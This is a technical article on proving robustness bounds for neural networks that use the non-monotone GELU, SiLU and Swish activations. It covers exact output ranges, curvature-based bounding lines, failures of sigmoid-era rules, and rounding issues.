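# Verifying neural networks with non-monotone activations: GELU, SiLU and Swish

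## How verifiers bound a network, and the shape of GELU, SiLU and Swish

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network's output stays within a stated limit for every input in some region. Such a proof covers inputs that were never tested, including ones an attacker might look for.

A neural network alternates between layers that compute weighted sums of their inputs and nonlinear activation functions applied to each sum. The activation functions make verification hard, since weighted sums are easy to reason about. Most verification methods were designed around ReLU, max(x, 0), whose graph is two straight pieces joined at zero. GELU, SiLU and Swish are smooth relatives of ReLU that have replaced it in many image models and most large language models. As its input increases, each one falls slightly below zero, reaches a minimum and then rises from there on. ReLU, sigmoid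 and tanh never decrease, and rules for bounding them often depend on that.

### The verification problem

Most of the research works with one property, robustness around a single image. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines it for an image x₀ whose pixel values can each move up or down by at most ε, so the allowed images fill a small box around x₀. The function h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x₀ if h(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

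On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they mostly set ε to 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level scale and too small a change to notice. But a CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, and moving each by −1, 0 or +1 step already gives 3³⁰⁷² images, far too many to check one by one.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) frames the same question as an optimisation problem, finding the largest violation of the property anywhere in the box. If that maximum is zero or less, the property holds. Solving the problem exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons, according to *Efficient Neural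 Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). A ReLU network can at least be split into finitely many linear cases, one for each pattern of neurons switched on or off, but a GELU network can't, because no stretch of GELU's graph is straight.

Practical verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on h instead of its exact minimum. The bound must be sound, meaning that it holds at every point of the region. A single unsound step can make a verifier certify a network that fails. Shi and colleagues found a probable case of unsoundness while collecting published results for sigmoid networks. An earlier verifier had reported 96 of 100 test images as verified on one network, although an attack showed that at most 92 could be soundly verified.

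A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property. A bounding method on its own is usually sound but incomplete. If its lower bound on h is above zero, it has proved the property. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the property or the bound may just be loose. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller cases.

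### From intervals to lines

Interval arithmetic is the sound method that needs the least computation. Each input to a neuron lies in a known interval, and the neuron computes the sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The lowest possible z uses the lower end of the interval for each input with a positive weight and the upper end for each input with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the highest. These two values form the neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u], which is proven to contain the number that enters its activation function. The range of the activation function over [l, u] then serves as an input interval for the next layer.

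Interval arithmetic discards the fact that neurons share inputs. It allows one neuron to sit at its lowest value while another sits at its highest, even when no single image could produce both. Linear bound propagation retains much of that dependence. It encloses the activation function f between two straight lines over the pre-activation interval, a pair that the field calls a linear relaxation:

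pz + q ≤ f(z) ≤ rz + s, for every z in [l, u].

The method then works backwards from the output. Suppose it has already reached a lower bound on h in which the neuron's output f(z) appears with some coefficient A. One step replaces f(z) by a line:

A·f(z) ≥ A(pz + q) if A ≥ 0

A·f(z) ≥ A(rz + s) if A < 0

A positive coefficient takes the lower line. A negative one takes the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. (For an upper bound on h the two lines swap roles.) The bound is now linear in z, and z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier can substitute that sum exactly and lose nothing. It repeats both substitutions, layer by layer, until only the input remains:

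h(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c.

The right-hand side is smallest over the box when each input moves by ε from x₀ in the direction that lowers the expression, so its minimum is its value at x₀ minus ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

A small network shows the whole procedure. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and two hidden neurons with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Let the activation f be GELU and the output be

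h = f(z₁) − f(z₂) + 0.9.

The task is to prove h > 0. Both pre-activation intervals are [−1, 1]. On that interval, GELU starts at −0.159, falls to a minimum of −0.170, then rises to 0.841 at the right end. Interval arithmetic computes a lower bound on h from the lowest f(z₁) and the highest f(z₂), which gives −0.170 − 0.841 + 0.9 = −0.111. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove h > 0.

For the lines, take the chord through the two endpoints of the graph, 0.5z + 0.341, as the upper one, and the tangent at zero, 0.5z, as the lower one. Both are sound, because GELU curves upwards throughout [−1, 1]. The coefficient of f(z₁) is +1, so it takes the lower line; the coefficient of f(z₂) is −1, so it takes the upper. Hence

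h ≥ 0.5z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 0.341) + 0.9 = 0.5(z₁ − z₂) + 0.559 = x₂ + 0.559.

Since x₂ is at least −0.5, h is at least 0.059 and the property holds. x₁ cancels because both neurons depend on it, a relation that interval arithmetic could not use. The worst case in interval arithmetic combined z₁ ≈ −0.75 with z₂ = 1, which would require x₂ ≈ −0.88, outside the box.

The bound is exact here because the input (0.5, −0.5) gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, the points where the lines touch the graph. In a deep network, the bound is almost never exact. Each neuron adds a little slack, which widens the pre-activation intervals in later layers, and wider intervals require looser lines.

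The pre-activation intervals of a deep network come from the same procedure. Starting with the earliest layer, the verifier treats each hidden neuron as if it were the output and computes a lower and an upper bound for it. Kern and colleagues note that the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. The procedure is still much faster than exact solving. CROWN, the version by Zhang and colleagues, took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

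How much such a method can prove depends heavily on which lines it uses. DeepPoly, a method from 2019, propagates lines as CROWN does but picks different ones for sigmoid and tanh. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, on a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verified 30 of 100 images and CROWN verified 53. On a tanh network of the same size, DeepPoly verified 38 and CROWN 18. CROWN's theorem also extends to lines with negative slopes, which matters for functions that decrease, because the choice between the lower and upper line depends only on the sign of A. Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative slopes only to simplify the exposition.

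### Where the three functions come from

All three multiply the input by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the input:

GELU(x) = xΦ(x), SiLU(x) = xσ(x), Swish(x) = xσ(βx).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, and β is either a constant or a learned parameter. For large positive x, the gate is close to 1, so the function is close to x. For large negative x, the gate is close to 0 and the function approaches 0 from below.

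GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, came from an attempt to combine the activation function with dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) keep the input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise replace it with zero. GELU is the average result, xΦ(x). They also tried xσ(x), which they called the sigmoid linear unit, and found that it performed worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU.

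*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) derives xσ(x) differently, from the energy function of an older type of network, and uses it in agents that play Tetris and Atari games. The same formula appeared a third time in an automated search by Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), described in *Searching for Activation Functions*. Their program assembled candidates from elementary functions, trained a small image classifier with each one and kept those that scored best. They named the winner Swish. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. Swish is SiLU when β = 1 and the straight line x/2 when β = 0, and it approaches ReLU as β grows.

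Today's language models are built on the transformer architecture, and GELU became the standard activation in early transformers, including BERT and the first GPT models, and in Vision Transformers. More recent language models mostly use GELU or Swish inside gated units, which multiply the activation's output by a second weighted sum of the same input. Dauphin and colleagues introduced such units in 2016 with sigmoid as the activation, and Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed versions for the transformer with Swish (SwiGLU) and GELU (GEGLU). According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated unit, and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use it. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). The Nemotron-3 architecture is an exception and uses a squared ReLU, though in the experiments in *Training nGPT* (2026), SwiGLU reached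 a training loss about 1% lower and took up to 5% longer to run.

### Where they fall, rise and bend

GELU's shape follows from two derivatives. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ′(x) = φ(x) and φ′(x) = −xφ(x). The product rule gives

f′(x) = Φ(x) + xφ(x),

and differentiating once more gives

f″(x) = φ(x) + φ(x) − x²φ(x) = φ(x)(2 − x²).

Since φ is positive everywhere, f″ has the same sign as 2 − x². GELU is therefore convex (it curves upwards) between −√2 and √2 and concave (it curves downwards) outside that interval, with inflection points at ±√2 ≈ ±1.414.

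GELU's slope is close to zero far to the left. It decreases to −0.129 at −√2, increases to 1.129 at √2, and then decreases towards 1. The slope therefore changes sign only once, where Φ(x) = −xφ(x). This equation has no elementary solution, but solving it numerically gives x ≈ −0.752. GELU decreases up to that point, where it reaches its minimum of about −0.170, and increases after it.

SiLU behaves in the same way at a larger scale. Its second derivative is

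f″(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))(2 − x·tanh(x/2)),

which is zero where x·tanh(x/2) = 2, near ±2.40. Elfwing and colleagues found the extremes of the slope at those points, about −0.1 and 1.1. The minimum is about −0.278, at x ≈ −1.278.

Swish needs no separate analysis because, for positive β, xσ(βx) = SiLU(βx)/β, which is SiLU with both axes scaled by 1/β. This scaling moves landmarks such as the minimum but keeps the slopes at corresponding points the same.

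| | GELU | SiLU | Swish, β > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the minimum | −0.752 | −1.278 | −1.278/β |
| Minimum value | −0.170 | −0.278 | −0.278/β |
| Inflection points | ±1.414 | ±2.40 | ±2.40/β |
| Lowest and highest slope | −0.129, 1.129 | −0.10, 1.10 | −0.10, 1.10 |

The scaling matters in practice when networks learn β. In one image network that Ramachandran and colleagues trained, the learned values ranged from 0 to 1.5, so the location of the minimum varied between units. They also found that, in a trained network with β = 1, a large share of the inputs to the activation functions lay between −5 and 0, so a verifier that handled the dip badly would give poor bounds for many neurons.

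Software often replaces GELU with an approximation. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer two, xσ(1.702x) and a formula based on tanh, and Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU according to *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025). The function xσ(1.702x) is Swish with β = 1.702, and its minimum is about −0.164, while the minimum of exact GELU is about −0.170. A lower bound of −0.165 would therefore be sound for this approximation but false for GELU, so a proof has to use the formula that the network evaluates.

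All of these functions share a symmetry. Write f(x) = xG(x), where G is the gate. Both Φ and σ satisfy G(−x) = 1 − G(x), and therefore

f(−x) = −xG(−x) = −x(1 − G(x)) = f(x) − x.

The function f(x) − x/2 is therefore symmetric about the vertical axis. As a result, the inflection points of f come in pairs ±x, and its lowest and highest slopes add up to 1. The symmetry also halves the work of finding bounding lines. If a line with slope p and intercept q lies below f over [l, u], then the line with slope 1 − p and the same intercept lies below f over [−u, −l]. The same holds for lines above f.

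A verifier needs an activation function's output range over an input interval [l, u], and straight lines that bound the function from above and below on that interval. The range depends on where the function falls and rises, hence on the sign of f′, and evaluating only the endpoints fails when the minimum lies between them. The lines depend on how the function curves, hence on the sign of f″, and rules made for sigmoid, which has one inflection point, do not work for a function with two. One task can be easy on an interval where the other is not. Over [−1, 1], GELU falls and then rises, so its range requires the minimum as well as the endpoints, but it is convex throughout, so the chord is a sound upper bound and any tangent is a sound lower bound. Over [0, 3], GELU only rises, so the endpoints give the exact range, but it changes from convex to concave at √2, and a tangent can cross the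 graph. For example, the tangent at x = 2 is below GELU at 0 and above it at 3.

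## Output ranges: splitting the input interval at the minimum

Interval arithmetic needs the range of each activation function over its pre-activation interval [l, u]. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are continuous and never decrease, so the range of each is exactly [f(l), f(u)], which takes two evaluations to compute. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives this rule for exactly these three functions.

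Over [−3, −1], GELU's endpoint values are −0.004 and −0.159, so the rule returns an interval whose lower end is above its upper end. Sorting the two values fixes that, but the rule can also return a valid interval that is too narrow. Over [−2, 0], it returns [−0.046, 0]. GELU falls to −0.170 at about −0.752, so this interval covers only about a quarter of the true range. Adding more sample points doesn't make the rule sound. A sound range must contain the true range, whereas the function takes every sampled value, so a sampled range always lies inside the true one.

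*Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) explicitly assumes monotone activations because the endpoint rule takes little computation, and refers readers with other activations to methods that may take more. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, points to several tools that are presented as handling general activation functions, although their theory or code assumes monotone ones.

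### Three cases

The repair needs one extra fact about the function, the position c of its minimum. GELU, SiLU and Swish with positive β decrease up to c and increase after it, which leaves three cases:

1. If u ≤ c, return [f(u), f(l)].
2. If l ≥ c, return [f(l), f(u)].
3. If l < c < u, return [f(c), max(f(l), f(u))].

The resulting range is exact. In case 2 the function increases across the whole interval, so the argument for ReLU applies unchanged. In case 1 it decreases, so the range runs from f(u) to f(l). In case 3, f falls from f(l) to f(c) and then rises to f(u). Because f is continuous, it takes every value between f(c) and f(l) on the left part and every value between f(c) and f(u) on the right. Both sets of values start at f(c), so together they form one interval from f(c) to the larger of f(l) and f(u).

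| GELU over | Case | Endpoint rule | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | 1 | [−0.004, −0.159] | [−0.159, −0.004] |
| [−0.5, 1] | 2 | [−0.154, 0.841] | [−0.154, 0.841] |
| [−2, 0] | 3 | [−0.046, 0] | [−0.170, 0] |
| [−3, −0.5] | 3 | [−0.004, −0.154] | [−0.170, −0.004] |

In the last row the upper end comes from the left endpoint, and sorting the endpoint values would still miss the minimum.

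For Swish, c and f(c) depend on β. A unit with β = 0.5 has a minimum of −0.557, so a verifier that used SiLU's minimum of −0.278 for that unit would be unsound.

Meyer proves a more general version, for functions that fall to a global minimum, rise to a global maximum and then fall again. The lowest value on [l, u] is the global minimum if it occurs in the interval, and the smaller endpoint value otherwise. Likewise, the highest value is the global maximum if it occurs in the interval, and the larger endpoint value otherwise. Any of the three pieces may be missing. For example, GELU has no final fall, and ReLU has only the rise. Meyer's method places requirements on both the function and its derivative. Of the activation functions he found in the literature, only the binary step and the Gaussian e^(−x²) did not meet them.

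### How a false range becomes a false proof

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and two GELU neurons with

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.

Both pre-activation intervals are [−2, 0]. The output is h = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + 0.2, and the property to verify is h > 0.

The endpoint rule gives a lower bound of −0.046 on each f(z) and so 0.109 on h, and the verifier reports the property as proved. But the property is false, because at x₁ = 0.25, x₂ = 0, both neurons receive −0.75 and h is about −0.140. With the exact range, the lower bound on h is also −0.140, and the verifier correctly does not certify the network.

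Linear bound propagation can produce false bounds if it uses a false range, even when its rule for drawing the lines is correct. Suppose that h feeds another GELU neuron instead of being the output. The endpoint rule gives that neuron the interval [0.109, 0.2], although its input can be as low as −0.140. GELU is convex between −0.140 and 0.2, so the chord over [0.109, 0.2] is a valid upper bound on that interval but falls below GELU to the left of it. At −0.140 the chord has the value −0.096 and GELU is −0.062, so the "upper" line is too low by about 0.03.

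### The range of the slope

The same method bounds how steep the function can be on an interval. GELU's slope switches between rising and falling at the inflection points ±√2, and it has the shape that Meyer's rule covers. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) describes evaluating f′ at l, at u and at any of ±√2 that lie in the interval, then taking the smallest and largest results.

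The slopes at the ends of [−3, −1] are −0.012 and −0.083, but the slope reaches its minimum of −0.129 at −√2, inside the interval, so the slope range is [−0.129, −0.012]. Evaluating f′ only at the ends would miss this minimum, just as evaluating f only at the ends can miss the minimum of f. The slope range is [−0.129, 0.5] over [−2, 0] and [0.5, 1.129] over [0, 3].

The limits for the whole real line, −0.129 and 1.129, are easier to pin down than the minimum of GELU itself, since the turning points are known exactly. The upper one is

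f′(√2) = Φ(√2) + 1/(e√π) ≈ 1.1289,

and the lower one is 1 minus that.

A slope range yields a Lipschitz constant, a number L with |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b. The smallest such number is the largest absolute slope, which is about 1.129 for GELU and 1 for ReLU. A bound for a whole network multiplies the constants of its layers, so twelve GELU activation layers contribute a factor of 1.129¹² ≈ 4.3 in addition to the weights, compared with 1 for ReLU. The constants can be much smaller on the actual pre-activation intervals. For GELU on [−3, −1], L is 0.129. Some methods for building bounding lines also depend on these constants.

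Slope ranges are most useful when a verifier compares two related values. Suppose f is GELU, x lies in [−2, 0], and we want to bound f(x + 0.1) − f(x). Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, as [−0.170, 0.054] and [−0.170, 0], which gives [−0.170, 0.224] for the difference. But the difference equals 0.1 times the slope at some point between −2 and 0.1, where slopes range from −0.129 to 0.580, so it lies in [−0.013, 0.058]. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* needs GELU's slope range for a similar relaxation, which bounds the difference between two functions.

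Meyer's bounding method multiplies the slope ranges of successive layers with their weights to get a range for the derivative of each output with respect to each input. If a derivative can't change sign, the output is monotone in that input, so only the input's extreme values matter. If the sign can change, the method still evaluates two opposite corners of the input box but widens the result by an error term. On a single neuron, this gives looser bounds than the three-case rule. For GELU over [−2, 0], it gives [−0.303, 0.258], while the exact range is [−0.170, 0]. The method's advantage is that it can span several layers at once, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. No grouping of layers is always best, so the algorithm tries all L(L + 1)/2 blocks of consecutive layers in an L-layer network and intersects the resulting intervals.

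### Enclosing the minimum

The three-case rule is mathematically exact, but a program stores only an approximation of f(c), and a rounded decimal can be above the true minimum, which makes it an invalid lower bound. SiLU's minimum is −0.27846…, so the usual three-digit value of −0.278 is too high. GELU's minimum is −0.1699712…, so −0.170 is a safe lower bound, but −0.16997 is too high despite having more digits.

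A proven enclosure takes little work. For GELU, choose a = −0.752 and b = −0.751. The slope is about −0.00009 at a and 0.00034 at b, so the minimum lies between them. GELU is convex there and stays above its tangent at a, which gives

f(a) + f′(a)(b − a) ≤ f(c) ≤ f(a).

With numbers, f(c) lies between −0.1699713 and −0.1699711, and the verifier stores the lower of the two. (The values of f and f′ at a and b need guaranteed error bounds of their own.)

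The position c is also uncertain, so the program can't tell which case applies when an endpoint falls between a and b. It can then safely use case 3, which at worst makes the range slightly too wide. The lower end in case 3 is the lowest value the function takes anywhere, and a function that falls and then rises always has its highest value on an interval at one of the endpoints.

### Two formulas with one name

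Software computes GELU in two common ways. The exact version obtains Φ from the error function erf:

GELU(x) = 0.5x(1 + erf(x/√2)).

The other is the tanh formula that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as an approximation:

0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))).

Exact GELU and its tanh approximation never differ by more than about 0.0005, which is too little to matter for accuracy but enough to make a bound wrong. The minimum of the tanh version is about −0.17004, so a lower bound of −0.170 is sound for exact GELU but not for the approximation. At −3 the approximation is higher than exact GELU (−0.00364 compared with −0.00405), so an upper bound of −0.004 on [−3, −1] is also sound only for exact GELU.

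It isn't always clear whether a network runs the exact GELU or the tanh version. MathWorks' *GELU Layer* documentation offers both as settings and recommends the tanh version for reproducing models built with it. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, recognises either formula in an imported model and replaces it with a single GELU operation. OpenVINO's *GELU* specification defines that operation as xΦ(x), with no attributes to record which formula the original model used. A proof about the imported file may therefore concern a slightly different function from the one that runs.

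### Rounding

The verifier's own floating-point arithmetic rounds almost every result. The standard remedy is directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that errors can only widen an interval. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes basing network verification on solvers that work this way. The processor provides the rounding modes for addition and multiplication, but usually not for exp, tanh and erf. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that the C99 language standard leaves the accuracy of these library functions to each implementation. A rigorous verifier therefore needs either a library that returns guaranteed enclosures, such as Arb, or a justified error margin.

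Rounding in the network's own arithmetic is a separate problem, because most proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers. Rounding can remove properties of the ideal function. For example, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic its value drops from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. The three-case rule assumes that the function only rises or only falls between the points it evaluates, so an interior value of the computed function can lie slightly outside the "exact" range.

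Rounding affects GELU more visibly. At x = −6, erf(x/√2) is so close to −1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to −1, and the erf formula returns zero instead of about −0.000000006. The program can therefore violate a property, such as having a negative output, that holds for the exact function. Such errors are tiny, but an adversary can look for inputs where they change the outcome. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 work by Jia and Rinard that used numerical error to refute robustness claims about verified networks.

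*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) propagates intervals through sequence models such as Mamba, whose layers contain SiLU. Its certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic, with the constants that the code stores in 64-bit precision, and not to a deployed 32-bit copy. Xie and Alanwar recomputed most of the reported certificates with outward rounding, but the results still rely on one assumption about the mathematical library's accuracy, which they measured but did not prove.

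### Formally checked code

A proof assistant can remove much of this uncertainty because it accepts a theorem only after checking every step. TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in the proof assistant Lean, uses the same definition of a network to run it and to prove bounds about it. However, its GELU rules use the tanh formula and estimate the range from the endpoints and one fixed critical point. TorchLean's *GELU Operator Bounds* documentation describes them as "executable transfer rules, not unconditional enclosure theorems". Proving a theorem with them requires either assuming that they are sound or substituting a proved relaxation.

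The warning should be taken literally, because the same documentation places GELU's "small bump" near −1.5, about twice as far from zero as the minimum. A range rule that evaluated GELU there would return −0.100 as the lower bound on [−2, 0], when the true minimum is −0.170. The documentation also uses the tangent as the upper bound and the chord as the lower bound where GELU is convex, which is backwards. A second, generic version treats GELU as ReLU. This would be easy to repair, because GELU is never above ReLU and, by the symmetry f(−x) = f(x) − x, never more than 0.16998 below it. Subtracting 0.16998 from ReLU's lower bound therefore gives a sound lower bound for GELU.

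TorchLean's *Supplemental Activation Operators* correctly puts SiLU's minimum near −1.28. Some helper functions in the same file, including one for the sigmoid, are low-order Taylor approximations without proven error bounds, and the documentation recommends intervals from Arb when soundness matters. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* has a general theorem that turns an accepted certificate into a true bound. The theorem assumes that every operator's rule is sound, and for functions such as tanh and sigmoid the user has to supply the proof. An accepted certificate therefore proves a bound for a GELU network only if someone has separately proved the GELU rule.

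LeanCert, another Lean library, comes closer to an unconditional result. It implements the tanh version of GELU by composing interval operations that each have a soundness proof. The resulting bounds are loose because GELU is a product of x and a gate, and interval multiplication doesn't account for both factors depending on the same x. Over [−2, 0], x lies in [−2, 0] and the gate in about [0.023, 0.5], so the product gives [−1, 0]. This interval is sound, but its lower bound is nearly six times the true minimum of about −0.17.

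The three-case rule works well with verified arithmetic because a program then needs interval operations only to enclose the numbers f(l), f(u) and f(c). Each calculation starts from a single point or a very narrow interval, so treating repeated occurrences of the input as independent widens the result very little. LeanCert already has most of what this requires for exact GELU, since it can produce proven enclosures of erf and prove that an equation has exactly one root in an interval.

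Another approach is to verify the program that computes GELU, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested how well general-purpose software verifiers do this on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs with known answers. Six of the programs concern GELU in its erf form: three check linear bounds on the function, two check its rate of change, and one checks monotonicity, which the exact function has only on part of its domain. The team found the correct answers for the 57 activation-function properties by trying every possible 32-bit input, and 44 of them hold.

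The verifiers did poorly even on single activation functions. Each of the eight tools had 900 seconds of processor time per program. On the 57 activation properties, the average tool gave a correct verdict in 25% of cases, a wrong one in 16%, and none in the rest. ESBMC did best, with 27 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. CBMC had 23 correct and 33 wrong, and Pinaka had 19 correct and 36 wrong. The published results group all activation functions together, so they don't show how the tools did on GELU alone.

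Calls to mathematical library functions caused much of the trouble. CBMC often assumed that these calls could return almost any number, so it reported violations that could not occur. When the team supplied source code for the functions, wrong verdicts across the entire benchmark fell from 121 to 25 for CBMC and from 82 to 5 for Pinaka. On whole networks with 64 to 512 neurons, which the team took from a verification competition, only CBMC solved any instances, 80 out of 331.

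## Straight-line bounds derived from the curvature

Most published rules for bounding smooth activations were designed for sigmoid and tanh. These functions are S-shaped. They increase everywhere and are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues choose the bounding lines according to this curvature. On an interval to the right of zero, the chord is the lower line and any tangent is an upper line. To the left of zero, the roles are swapped. On an interval that contains zero, the upper line passes through the graph's left endpoint and is tangent to the concave part, while the lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent to the convex part.

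DeepPoly uses the same chords but skips the search for touching points. Where it has no chord, it draws a line through an endpoint, using the smaller of the activation's slopes at the two endpoints. Neither set of rules is safe for GELU.

### Two sigmoid rules that fail

DeepPoly's shortcut works for sigmoid because the slope increases until x = 0 and decreases afterwards, so the smallest slope on any interval is at one of the endpoints. A line through the left endpoint with that slope stays on or below the curve over the whole interval.

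GELU's slope has its minimum at −√2, which can lie inside the interval. On [−2, 1] the endpoint slopes are −0.085 and 1.083, so the rule gives the lower line

−0.0455 − 0.0852(x + 2).

But GELU's slope keeps falling after −2, until it reaches −0.129 at −√2. The function therefore drops below its supposed lower bound just right of −2 and stays below it until about −0.60. At GELU's minimum, the line is at −0.152 and the function is at −0.170. The largest error is 0.028, near −1.01.

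This error can produce a false proof. Suppose the output is h = f(z) + 0.0852z + 0.23, with z in [−2, 1]. Terms like 0.0852z appear when a network adds a layer's input back to its output. With the faulty line, the z terms almost cancel and the lower bound on h is 0.014, so the verifier reports h > 0 as proved, even though h is −0.014 at z = −1.

Replacing the smaller endpoint slope with the true minimum slope, −0.129, makes the line a sound lower bound, but a very loose one. At x = 1, the line is at −0.432, while GELU is 0.841.

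The rule for positive inputs fails for a different reason. It uses the chord as a lower bound because sigmoid is concave to the right of zero, but GELU is convex up to √2. On [0, 1] the chord is 0.841x, which is 0.421 at x = 0.5, while GELU is 0.346 there. The tangent at 0.5 also fails as an upper bound, since it is only 0.779 at x = 1, where GELU is 0.841.

### Checking a line at four points

A verifier can catch such errors by checking only a few points. The gap between a line and a smooth function is smallest either at an endpoint or where the two have the same slope, so if the line is on the correct side at those points, the bound holds across the whole interval.

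*Certified but Private* (2026) proves this for S-shaped functions, which have the same slope as the line at two points at most, so it is enough to check those points and the two endpoints. Four checks are also enough for GELU, because its slope takes no value more than twice. DeepPoly's line on [−2, 1] passes the check at both endpoints but fails at −1.008, where GELU again has the line's slope of −0.085. At that point the line is at −0.130, above GELU's value of −0.158.

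PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private*, uses the idea to let a company prove that its network is robust without revealing the weights. The four-point check would leak information because it shows which equal-slope points lie inside [l, u], and l and u depend on the weights. PANDA therefore tests a slightly stricter condition that does not require checking which points lie inside. PANDA does not cover GELU, but on networks with four layers of 1,024 neurons, a proof took about five and a half minutes for sigmoid or tanh and just under four minutes for ReLU.

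The check can reject a bad line, but finding a good one requires knowing where the function is convex and where it is concave.

### Intervals on one side of zero

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international verification competitions in 2023 and 2024, originally had no tunable lines for GELU. Shi and colleagues added them, with a case distinction that depends on whether the interval contains zero. GELU's inflection points are at ±√2, so an interval on one side of zero contains at most one of them.

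When the input interval contains no inflection point, the standard rules apply. If GELU is convex on the interval, the chord is the upper line and any tangent is a sound lower line. If it is concave, these roles are reversed.

With one inflection point inside, the verifier has to choose tangents more carefully. Write

T(t, x) = f(t) + f′(t)(x − t)

for the value at x of the tangent that touches the graph at t. If the contact point t moves, this value changes at the rate f″(t)(x − t). In a convex stretch, moving t to the right therefore raises the tangent at every x to the right of t and lowers it at every x to the left. In a concave stretch the effects are reversed.

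On [0.5, 3], GELU is convex up to √2 and concave after it. A lower line should touch the convex part. The tangent at 0.5 reaches 2.514 at x = 3, below GELU's 2.996. As the contact point t moves right, the tangent's value at 3 rises, and it equals GELU's at t ≈ 0.976. Every contact point from 0.5 to that t gives a sound lower line. On the convex part, the line is sound because a convex function lies above its tangents. On the concave part, GELU minus the tangent is a concave function that is not negative at either end, √2 or 3, so it can't be negative in between.

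The upper line is tangent to GELU on its concave part and must not fall below GELU at the left endpoint, 0.5. The tangent at 2 fails because its value at 0.5 is 0.327, below GELU's 0.346. Moving the point of tangency t to the right raises the tangent's value at 0.5, and every tangent from t ≈ 2.114 to t = 3 is a sound upper line.

Sometimes no contact point gives a valid tangent bound. On [0, 3], even the tangent at 3 passes below GELU at 0, so no tangent to the concave part is a valid upper line, but the chord is. GELU is steeper than the chord at 3, so the tangent there lies below the chord to the left of 3. GELU's concave part lies below that tangent and therefore below the chord. The convex part is at or below the chord at both ends, and therefore throughout. On [1, 3], even the tangent at 1 passes above GELU at 3, so no tangent to the convex part is a valid lower line, and the chord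 is a sound lower line instead.

On negative intervals the order is concave, then convex, so a rule written for the sigmoid's order picks the wrong parts. The symmetry f(−x) = f(x) − x turns a sound tangent at t for one interval into a sound tangent at −t for the mirrored one. On [−3, −0.5], the lower lines therefore touch the curve between −0.976 and −0.5, and the upper lines touch it between −3 and −2.114.

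| Interval | Curvature of GELU | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within [−√2, √2] | Convex | Any tangent | Chord |
| Entirely beyond √2 or −√2 | Concave | Chord | Any tangent |
| l ≥ 0, with √2 inside | Convex, then concave | Tangent to the convex part, or chord | Tangent to the concave part, or chord |
| u ≤ 0, with −√2 inside | Concave, then convex | Tangent to the convex part, or chord | Tangent to the concave part, or chord |
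| l < 0 < u | Convex around zero, concave in any part beyond ±√2 | Tangent to the convex part | Chord |

### Intervals that contain zero

When l < 0 < u, the interval can contain both inflection points, and the rule for S-shaped curves no longer applies. Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper line, whatever the values of l and u.

The proof depends on the chord's slope. Since f(u) = uΦ(u) lies between 0 and u, and f(l) = lΦ(l) lies between l and 0, the rise f(u) − f(l) is positive and smaller than u − l. The chord's slope is therefore between 0 and 1.

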